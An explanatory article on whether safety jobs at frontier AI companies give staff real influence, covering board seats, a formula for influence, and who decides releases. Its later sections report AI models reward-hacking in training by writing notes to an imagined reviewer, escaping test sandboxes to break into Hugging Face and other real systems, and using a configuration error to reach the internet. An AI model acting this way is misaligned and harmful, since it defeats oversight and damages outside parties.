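# Safety jobs at frontier AI companies as a way to influence the companies

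## What the argument says and where it came from

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Leading AI companies*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, credits the world's most powerful systems to a handful of companies and labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have a public purpose. OpenAI's charter, as Fortune (2024) summarises it, commits the company to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that can do the most economically valuable work humans now do, in a way that benefits everyone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

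These companies also employ safety staff, whose main job is to reduce serious risks from the company's own AI, including theft of a model, deliberate misuse, and loss of human control over a very capable system. Many people who take these jobs worried about such risks long before they applied. They want to do the safety work, and they often also expect to change what the company decides. That expectation rests on an argument about influence that people had already acted on by 2017.

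### The jobs and how many people hold them

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review by the best-known adviser in this field, picks out four kinds of job aimed at catastrophic risk:

- Technical safety research and engineering. Alignment researchers try to make models do what people intend, interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and threat modellers work out how a model could cause serious harm. Evaluation staff, who test models for dangerous abilities, do closely related work.
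- Company safety policy. These staff write and run the safety framework, a company's published rules on what it will test and do before training or releasing more dangerous models. Anthropic produced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed within about a year.
- Governance research and advocacy, much of it directed at governments. 80,000 Hours sees a conflict of interest here, because the company is helping to shape rules for itself and its competitors.
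- Information security, which includes protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Direct work is research, testing or security work that reduces risk whether or not it changes the minds of company leaders, such as keeping model weights from being stolen. Influence from inside is a change in a company decision that would not have happened without a given employee or group of employees, such as a one-month delay to a release because an evaluator objected. Most safety jobs involve some of both, in very different proportions. Security is mostly direct work, but the effect of drafting a safety framework depends almost entirely on whether leaders adopt the draft and keep to it.

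The line between safety work and other AI work is often unclear. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Researchers widely count it as an alignment technique, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field by making models more useful. Critics call it safetywashing when a company deliberately presents ordinary product or capability work as safety work to gain trust or recruits. Applicants can also be steered away from safety work during hiring. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead.

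No company figure settles how many people do this work. The most quoted recent estimate comes from a March column by Bloomberg's Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 are at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those two figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share the remaining 170 or so.

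The estimate is uncertain because, as Mentat points out, Olson did not disclose a counting method, and "safety" could cover anything from alignment research to content moderation. It is also becoming outdated, since OpenAI was reported that same week to be planning to nearly double its headcount during 2026. A low single-digit share is still plausible given the companies' job postings. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the roles open in early March and found that research of every kind made up 12% of Anthropic's postings and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Postings show whom a company wants to hire next but are weak evidence of who already works there, so they support the estimate only loosely.

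A small safety team might have little influence in a company that mostly builds and sells products. One more person might also make a visible difference on a team that small. Headcount alone is not enough to establish either.

### The argument in four steps

People rarely write the argument out in full. Set down as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. A few companies will make decisions that greatly affect whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe.
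2. People inside those companies see the decisions coming, and leaders hear what they have to say.
3. People who worry about catastrophe will, once inside, press for safer choices.
4. So people who worry about catastrophe should take jobs at these companies.

The least disputed part of the argument is that the companies are important. They decide whether to train a larger model, when to release it, how much computing power to give to safety research and what to ask of governments. But 80,000 Hours notes that they all face the same commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, and expects that pressure to make them behave more alike. To the extent that this is right, each company has less choice than it appears to, and an employee has less to influence.

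Staff clearly learn a good deal that outsiders do not, which can help them see a decision coming, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone listens to them. The claim that staff are listened to often reaches candidates through a hiring pitch, which is what a company, team or adviser tells them about the effect they would have in the job. 80,000 Hours, one such adviser, thinks most employees who describe the good their company does are honest, but warns that they are also selected for believing in its decisions. In the 2023 version of its review, it told readers that they would probably not influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior or likely to become so, but that they might become part of an organisation's "conscience". It added that criticism carries more force from a high performer, so an employee should spend almost all working time on doing the job well.

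The same review listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the main advantages of working there. The August 2024 rewrite dropped that item. The text now says that wanting to influence culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a role, though it can be a bonus.

The argument also assumes that worried people stay worried and keep pressing the company. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against these jobs because surroundings change people's views without any argument they would endorse on reflection. Colleagues may also have good arguments, in which case the change is an improvement. Pay packages also often reward staying, and some employees remain after they think they should have left. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid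 former employees to criticise the company. Outsiders trying to learn how much influence safety staff had therefore lacked some of the best witnesses.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on a comparison with the person who would otherwise have filled the job. If that person would have pressed for the same choices, the candidate's influence adds nothing. 80,000 Hours is wary of using the claim that someone else would take the job to excuse harmful work. It argues that a job offer is some evidence that the candidate will do the work better than the next person in line, and that fast hiring at high salaries suggests the companies are short of talent. A candidate who dismisses the harm because someone else would do it anyway cannot consistently claim credit for all of the good.

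The harm most often at issue is acceleration, which means that more powerful AI arrives sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours believes the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies have this effect, including those in sales and fundraising. It thinks jobs aimed at catastrophic risk are less likely to. A counter-argument is that slower progress now could lead to a faster and more dangerous burst later, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime.

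Finally, the candidate could work elsewhere, such as at a government body like the UK AI Security Institute or a nonprofit evaluator like METR. These options also differ in how much career capital they offer, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that let someone do more good in later jobs. 80,000 Hours rates the frontier companies among the best places to gain career capital, which is a reason to join one even without any influence over it.

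### Open Philanthropy's seat on the OpenAI board

The clearest early attempt to act on this reasoning came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant ($10 million a year for three years) to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

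Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was probably useful in itself, but wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to play a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It thought that if transformative AI (AI that changes society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any organisation working only on risk reduction. It also thought planning ten or more years ahead was close to guesswork, so a close relationship that let it react to many situations would be more useful than any single line of research. Finally, it expected involvement with a leading developer to make safety research more respectable and to improve careers for people who wanted to do it.

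Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for close analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy's first follow-up question was whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in its own thinking. It planned informal yearly reviews, with a deeper one before any renewal.

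Hoffman (2017) criticized Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, arguing that if the money did not mean much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, namely a respected funder's endorsement of it as a safety venture. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The objection also applies to jobs, since a company that hires well-regarded safety researchers gains some of their reputation whether or not it takes their advice.

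The two sides were also close personally. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. An early OpenAI post lists Karnofsky as one of only four directors. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he resigned in autumn 2021 over a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a direct competitor, with her brother.

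Karnofsky had invited Helen Toner to take his place on OpenAI's board, according to the encyclopedia entry *Helen Toner*, and OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy and was now director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank it had funded, so Open Philanthropy still had a link to the board, though a looser one. That link lasted until November 2023. That month the board, with Toner on it, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and Toner was among the directors who lost their seats (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

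Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an answer to its first question, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the board seat changed between 2017 and 2021, though it may have had successes that were never made public. There is public evidence that a director's power is limited. Directors can vote on who runs the company, which researchers and policy drafters cannot do, but when the board used that power to remove the chief executive, the decision did not last. The staff used their leverage that week to bring him back.

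The people involved did not give up on working from within. Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Karnofsky works there. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, returned in September 2026 as a director. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had seats on the boards of both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company, but the foundation specifies that he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

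### Where people stand now

Some people would join a frontier AI company for the direct work, because they think some safety jobs reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. This position is the closest to 80,000 Hours' current advice.

People who would take a safety job at a frontier AI company for the influence hope to change the company and, through it, the industry. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues that a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures that competitors might adopt, and can try out policies that regulators could later require.

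Others would join only some companies, because they think the companies differ widely in how much they devote to safety, with Anthropic at the top. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes this view as widely held in the AI safety community.

Some people would not join at all, because they think the talent and goodwill of worried people help fuel the race those people fear. This complaint is common. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, lists support for the leading companies among the movement's most often named mistakes.

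## Stating a claim of influence so that it can be checked

To show that they chose well, someone who takes a safety job for the direct work needs evidence that the work reduced a risk. If they took the same job to influence the company, they need evidence that the company made a decision it would not otherwise have made. This is harder to get, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without them.

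### Separating direct work from influence

One way to separate the value of a job's direct work from the value of its influence is to suppose that company leaders will make every decision as they would have without this employee. Any good the job still does is direct work. 80,000 Hours reasons similarly when it guesses that securing powerful systems does good however responsible the company is, while the value of a communications job depends on where the company is heading.

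Technical research is harder to split into direct work and influence. If a researcher publishes a method for catching deceptive models and other groups pick it up, that is direct work. Getting the same method into the company's own product requires people outside the safety team to agree. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, explained to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 why that agreement is hard to get. Gemini, the company's main model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed and command of many languages. A change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. A candidate for a research job should estimate separately what the research would achieve if Google DeepMind never used it.

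In its career review, 80,000 Hours mainly emphasises direct work. Safety staff inside a company may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would have outside, which can improve their research whether or not leaders listen to them. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a role mainly for the influence because it believes that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often make no difference and can backfire. An employee who argues badly may leave colleagues thinking that the arguments for caution are weak. Arguing well takes social skill and some practice at discussing catastrophe with people from other intellectual backgrounds. 80,000 Hours is somewhat more hopeful about smaller companies. These are judgements informed by three surveys of people it regards as experts, not by a count of decisions that staff changed or failed to change.

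Beth Barnes, who runs METR and used to work at OpenAI, was blunter in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that the track record of people who join in order to shift their colleagues' views "looks pretty bad", because so many of them gave up and left. Some were introverted technical people who spent eight hours a day coding, which she thought made no sense as a way to specialise in influence. Barnes saw three better reasons to be inside:

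- doing internal politics as most of the job, for someone who is very good at it
- putting safety measures and tests into practice
- being ready to blow the whistle if the company misleads regulators

Barnes has a conflict of interest, since METR competes with the companies for researchers. People who quit in frustration are also easier to notice than people who stay and quietly get their way. She did acknowledge that a minority had done fairly well.

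### What a checkable claim has to name

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as getting someone to do something they would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers would all do so, but this would not show that he had power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. Similarly, a safety researcher who recommends a test that the company had already scheduled can't take credit for the test.

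Dahl thought the statement "the President has power over Congress" was close to useless. A fuller version would give the president's resources, how the president uses them, which actions by Congress this affects, and by how much. Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance when the president does not, the amount of power is 0.3.

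For a safety job, a claim of influence that someone could check has to name the decision, the channel, what the replacement hire would have done, and the evidence that would show success or failure. (The replacement hire is the person who would have filled the job otherwise.)

Anyone claiming influence should name a specific decision and who makes it. The decision could be whether to release a particular model in March, or how much computing power the alignment team gets next year, but "safety culture" is too vague. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that newcomers often picture a large company as a single decision-maker. Leaders delegate most decisions, and only the important or disputed ones reach senior people. Nanda also found that many useful safety changes have no opponents, but fail to happen because nobody has the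 job of making them. Influence over these changes is probably much easier to get than influence over a release date, so a candidate should not treat evidence of one as evidence of the other.

An employee can affect a decision through four channels:

- Formal power is the authority to approve, delay or veto something. Most safety staff have none. The evidence for it is a written rule and a record of someone using it.
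- Useful work means results, code or advice that decision-makers choose to use. Nanda observed that they agree more readily to a change when the safety team has already written the code. Shah advised people with a proposal to set out exactly what the company should do and why it will not damage anything else. Nanda also described the trusted adviser, who calls an exaggerated warning exaggerated and so gets a hearing when a real one comes along.
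- Objection means telling managers, colleagues or a regulator that a plan is wrong while still working at the company. A dated memo is good evidence that it happened, but not that it worked.
- Leaving in public means resigning and saying why. Each person can do this only once per company, and it closes the other three channels to them there.

Many claims about influence describe only the channel for it, such as a senior title, a weekly meeting with the chief executive or access to unreleased models. Dahl warned against this. Such resources, and the methods people use, are worth studying because they usually help to produce results, but only the results show how much power someone has.

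The replacement hire is the hardest part of the claim to establish. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) concludes that the answer depends on how ability is distributed among applicants. The runner-up will do nearly as well if most of the good applicants are about equally good, but the company loses a lot if one applicant is far ahead of the rest and turns the job down. Influence also depends on whether the runner-up would have pressed for the same choice. If a safety team recruits mainly among people who worry about catastrophe, the runner-up will usually worry about it too.

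In its career review, 80,000 Hours calls replaceability "usually too hard to model" to treat as an important factor. That is a fair reason to avoid precise estimates, but a candidate who ignores the person who would otherwise be hired is assuming that this person would have had no influence. It is better to give a rough range, and if the claim holds up only at one end of the range, the candidate should say so.

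Anyone claiming influence needs to choose the evidence in advance, because almost any outcome can look like success afterwards. A safety researcher's dated recommendation, followed by a change of plan, is much better evidence than the researcher's memory of having been in favour, because it shows that the recommendation came first. Dahl illustrated why the order matters with a corporation whose president appears to be in charge, announcing every new policy and getting instant obedience, until an investigator finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy first. Failure also needs to be defined in advance. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested in May 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Your Biggest Lever* that people who join these companies write down what they will do if certain things happen and share the list with friends willing to hold them to it. He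 worried that standards slide gradually, so a person without such a list may never notice the moment to reassess.

Take a common promise to candidates: "you will have a seat at the table." It leaves out which table, who else sits there and whether anything has ever changed because of what someone in that seat said. With every detail invented, a checkable version might run:

> The company will decide in the spring whether to release its next large model. Before that decision, the head of evaluations will send the release committee a written recommendation. You will test whether the model can help with cyberattacks and write that part of the recommendation. In the past two years the committee has made nine such decisions and changed its plan after two of the recommendations. Our second-choice candidate would run the same tests but knows less about cyberattacks and might miss a problem you would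 catch. If the committee twice rejects a recommendation to wait and gives no written reason, this job does not have the influence we have described.

Neither the new employee nor the head of evaluations can block the release, so the channel of influence here is useful work. The committee changed its plans in two of nine decisions, so the recommendation mattered in at most 22% of them, and perhaps fewer, because the committee may have had other reasons for the changes. That figure also covers the whole evaluation team, not just the new employee. A company may refuse to share such a record with an applicant, but it can usually describe one past case and give the dates in order.

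Published claims of influence often leave out much of what a reader needs to check them. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI. Jade Leung, who once led governance there, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, went on to co-write the *AI 2027* report. Both examples are about what people did after they left, so they are evidence of career capital. Only the third concerns influence from inside. Current employees raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities, and the company responded with clarifications and commitments. The channel of influence is clear enough, but 80,000 Hours does not say there what OpenAI committed to, or whether criticism from outside would have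 produced the same response.

### Putting numbers on it

A claim in this form has enough parts for a rough calculation. The chance that an employee changes a decision is the product of three chances:

- A, the chance that a relevant decision arises while the employee works there
- H, the chance that decision-makers hear the employee before they decide, if it does arise
- C, the chance that hearing the employee changes the decision

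The difference the candidate makes is that product minus the same product for the replacement hire:

(A × H × C) for the candidate − (A × H × C) for the replacement hire

The numbers below are invented to show the method and do not estimate any real job.

| | Candidate | Replacement hire |
|---|---|---|
| A: a relevant decision arises | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H: decision-makers hear the employee in time | 0.3 | 0.3 |
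| C: hearing the employee changes the decision | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Product | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The candidate adds 0.3 percentage points. A recruiter who told the candidate "there is a 10% chance that leaders will change course because of you" would be quoting C alone, and would overstate the difference by a factor of about 33. Omitting A and H accounts for a factor of nearly 7, and omitting the replacement hire accounts for a further factor of 5.

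C is also easy to overestimate. Like Dahl's measure, it is a difference between two probabilities. If the company delays 30% of such releases when nobody objects and 40% when someone in this job does, C is 0.1. A candidate who counted every delay that followed an objection would put it at 0.4.

How long someone stays can matter more than how persuasive they are. Todd observed that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years there. Suppose a relevant decision has a 30% chance of first coming up in any given year. The chance that it comes up is then 51% over two years and 83% over five. With H and C as in the table, a candidate who leaves after two years has a product of about 1.5%, while a slightly less persuasive replacement hire who stays for five has about 2.0%. The company would then have been more open to influence with the replacement hire, unless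 the candidate's successor makes up the difference.

The formula also helps candidates with the old question of whether to join a careful company or a careless one. At a careless company the replacement hire may not worry about catastrophe at all, so the candidate has little to subtract for the replacement's influence. But leaders there are less likely to listen. If H falls to 0.1 and C to 0.05, and the replacement hire would have had no influence, the candidate adds 0.25 percentage points, close to the 0.3 in the table. Nanda's view fits this. He wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but thinks that to achieve much at the companies less interested in safety, people must be independent thinkers who know how to get things done in an organisation and can work calmly alongside colleagues they disagree with.

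A difference of 0.3 percentage points may still be a good reason to take a job. Suppose that changing the decision would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Taking the job would then lower that chance by 3 in 100,000, which would save 240,000 lives on average in a population of eight billion. But this estimate depends entirely on the one percentage point, which nobody can measure. Large stakes also add weight to small chances of doing harm, for instance through acceleration, and to small chances of doing good in another job. They are therefore a reason to compare the options carefully, but they don't show that joining is better.

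### Where the formula falls short

People often influence a company jointly. Nanda partly agreed with Barnes that researchers who mainly do research are badly placed to steer a company, but said that most people who improve safety at Google DeepMind do not try to steer it. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and everyone else supports them by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or building it. A junior researcher's own H may be close to zero even when the team's is high.

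Credit for a group's influence is hard to divide among its members. Suppose leaders will drop a plan if at least eight researchers object, and ten do. The leaders would still have dropped it if any one of the ten had stayed silent, so by the formula each researcher contributed nothing, although together they changed the decision. If exactly eight had objected, each could claim full credit. It makes more sense to apply the formula to the team first, and then ask what one more member would add.

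Safety proposals also compete with each other. If a company can make only a few safety changes at a time, as Shah said, then an employee who gets one adopted may have delayed another. The gain is the difference in value between the two proposals, which could be small even when the employee's success is real and well documented.

The three chances also change over the years. An adviser's reputation takes time to build, and Nanda found that a technique already running in a product makes it easier to win agreement for a related one later. Someone who counted changed decisions after the first year might find none and give up too early. Someone else might wait too long, since "my influence is still growing" can excuse any number of years without results. Intermediate signs help, such as whether decision-makers have started asking for the employee's advice before they decide. Nanda says that Shah,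 his own manager, became very influential in this way. Nanda is well placed to judge, but his opinion would be stronger evidence if he had named a particular decision that Shah influenced.

Some influence leaves no record. For example, leaders may drop an idea because they expect the safety team to object. The formula excludes such cases because it covers only those in which decision-makers hear from the employee.

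Finally, influence can be negative. Dahl gave the example of a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which reliably makes the boy go swimming instead. Dahl's measure does not depend on what the father wanted, and C should work the same way. If an employee's warnings are so frequent or so poorly argued that leaders become more willing to dismiss the next one, C is negative, even if the employee meant well. Employees are unlikely to notice this effect themselves, so they may benefit from asking colleagues who disagree with them how their arguments come across.

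## Checking who can delay or stop a release

Formal power is the easiest channel of influence for an outsider to check, because the companies' safety frameworks describe how they make release decisions. The frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly give safety staff an advisory role. Staff test the model and write up its risks, and senior leaders decide whether to release it. In 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic held models back and paused training, but there is much less evidence about who persuaded them to do so.

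### Who decides at each company

The main documents are version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025; version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026; and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assess the model (advice) | Reports on its abilities and its safeguards | A draft Risk Report | Safeguards and a safety case |
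| Others review the assessment (advice) | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Colleagues, and usually some outsiders | Same body that decides |
| Decision | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A "corporate governance body" |
| Power above that | A board committee can delay a launch | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Alphabet's management and board |

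OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so even the group's members can only advise. But in its published Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The people who judge which level a model has reached can therefore have a lot of influence over its release, even if they don't make the final decision.

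OpenAI reorganised that work in August 2026, when it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and a former leader of safety teams, Sandhini Agarwal, among recent departures. The new arrangement may work just as well, but applicants for evaluation jobs there should ask who now writes the reports and who reads them.

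At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a launch. In September 2024, Peters reported in The Verge that OpenAI was making it an independent committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, and that company leaders would brief it on the evaluations of major models. Its members are directors, not safety staff, although one, Paul Christiano, is an alignment researcher. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any launch that the committee delayed, though the committee's power may have discouraged some launches without leaving a record. Its only documented role in the events of summer 2026 was overseeing the company's review of a security incident, according to a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

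At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy models. The policy gives no other employee a share in this decision. It does not require the officer to come from a safety team, and it has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

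Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy does not specify the same steps for drafting, feedback and approval of these separate analyses. A candidate who expects to influence releases through the Risk Report should therefore ask what happens when a model is ready between reports.

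Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers are already creating. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also gave the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the broader legal power to elect a majority of the directors. In 2025, the Trust chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as a director. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that the Trust or the board has ever refused to approve a Risk Report.

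Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member also receives it. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report from retaliation, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. But the process covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks that leaders followed every rule and still made a dangerous decision has no designated place to appeal. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also had to share the full, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. It said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions, so a candidate should ask which version they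 would get.

Google DeepMind has given fewer details about who decides. Under the procedure in Google DeepMind (2025), when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability for misuse, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case arguing that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. "The appropriate corporate governance body" must then approve the safety case before general release. That phrase doesn't specify how many of the body's members work on safety or whether a researcher can take a disagreement to it. The 2026 version of the framework added a section on governance, but a commentary on it, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and criticised the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment.

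### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed public access to a model of this class by about two months.

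Anthropic's policy does not seem to have forced this decision. The capability thresholds in version 3.4 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. None is specifically about hacking, and the changelog has no record of one being dropped since April. Leaders therefore seem to have chosen to restrict the model because of what testers told them. The testers' work was probably necessary, since leaders could not have cited a leap in ability that nobody had measured. It's harder to argue that any particular tester changed the outcome, because a competent replacement would probably have noticed a jump that large. Leaders also had business reasons for caution, as a wave of attacks using a newly released Anthropic model would have badly damaged the company.

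There is better, more specific evidence about decisions made around the same time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's security team directed a company-wide effort in early April to strengthen its defences, overriding other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The account does not explain how much persuading the leaders needed, and Anthropic published it after a run of embarrassing incidents, when it had reason to emphasise earlier precautions. It is still strong evidence that security staff can redirect much of a company when leaders share their concern.

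The order of events is clearer for a smaller decision in February. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and padding its answers with caveats to score better on honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing the task properly. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April it also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and withdrew over 10% of the tasks until it had fixed them. A candidate may have a more realistic chance of securing interventions like these than of stopping a release, because they need agreement from far fewer people.

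Safety checks can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of the isolated computers on which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case involving an Anthropic model. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work.

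Reuters reported that Anthropic had paused cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) and *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a pause in training. Anthropic's own account shows that both happened. The company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. For several weeks, it also stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Most of that training had resumed by August 31.

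OpenAI's pause was broader. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. The company had also temporarily stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. Neither company announced a halt to all training.

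OpenAI paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) later attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that month. Training had resumed by October 24.

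### Who caused the pauses

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case is one of the clearest records of an internal warning that had no effect. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. When OpenAI's security team dealt with a related outage on July 5, the leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed or why the agents' messages mattered. The team rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed.

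In terms of the earlier formula, the decision to resume testing was a relevant one, but the team that had seen the danger early had no influence over it because the people deciding never properly heard from them. The team may have raised the problem poorly or with the wrong people, and OpenAI has acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

Other groups were also pressing the companies. Condon described demands from lawmakers and technical experts for slower development. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that OpenAI had put a training run on hold and asked whether Anthropic would do the same with comparable runs. This outside pressure makes it very hard to tell whether objections from safety staff affected either company's decision.

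Staff tests probably mattered more in the case of Astra, an OpenAI model that was still in development. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required. The decision came within a day of the conclusion, under a published rule that would not have applied if the testers had missed the hacking ability.

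Even so, the Astra decision came less than three weeks after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, when ignoring such a result would have been unusually damaging. A decision to slow a promising model with no recent incident would be stronger evidence of the framework's power.

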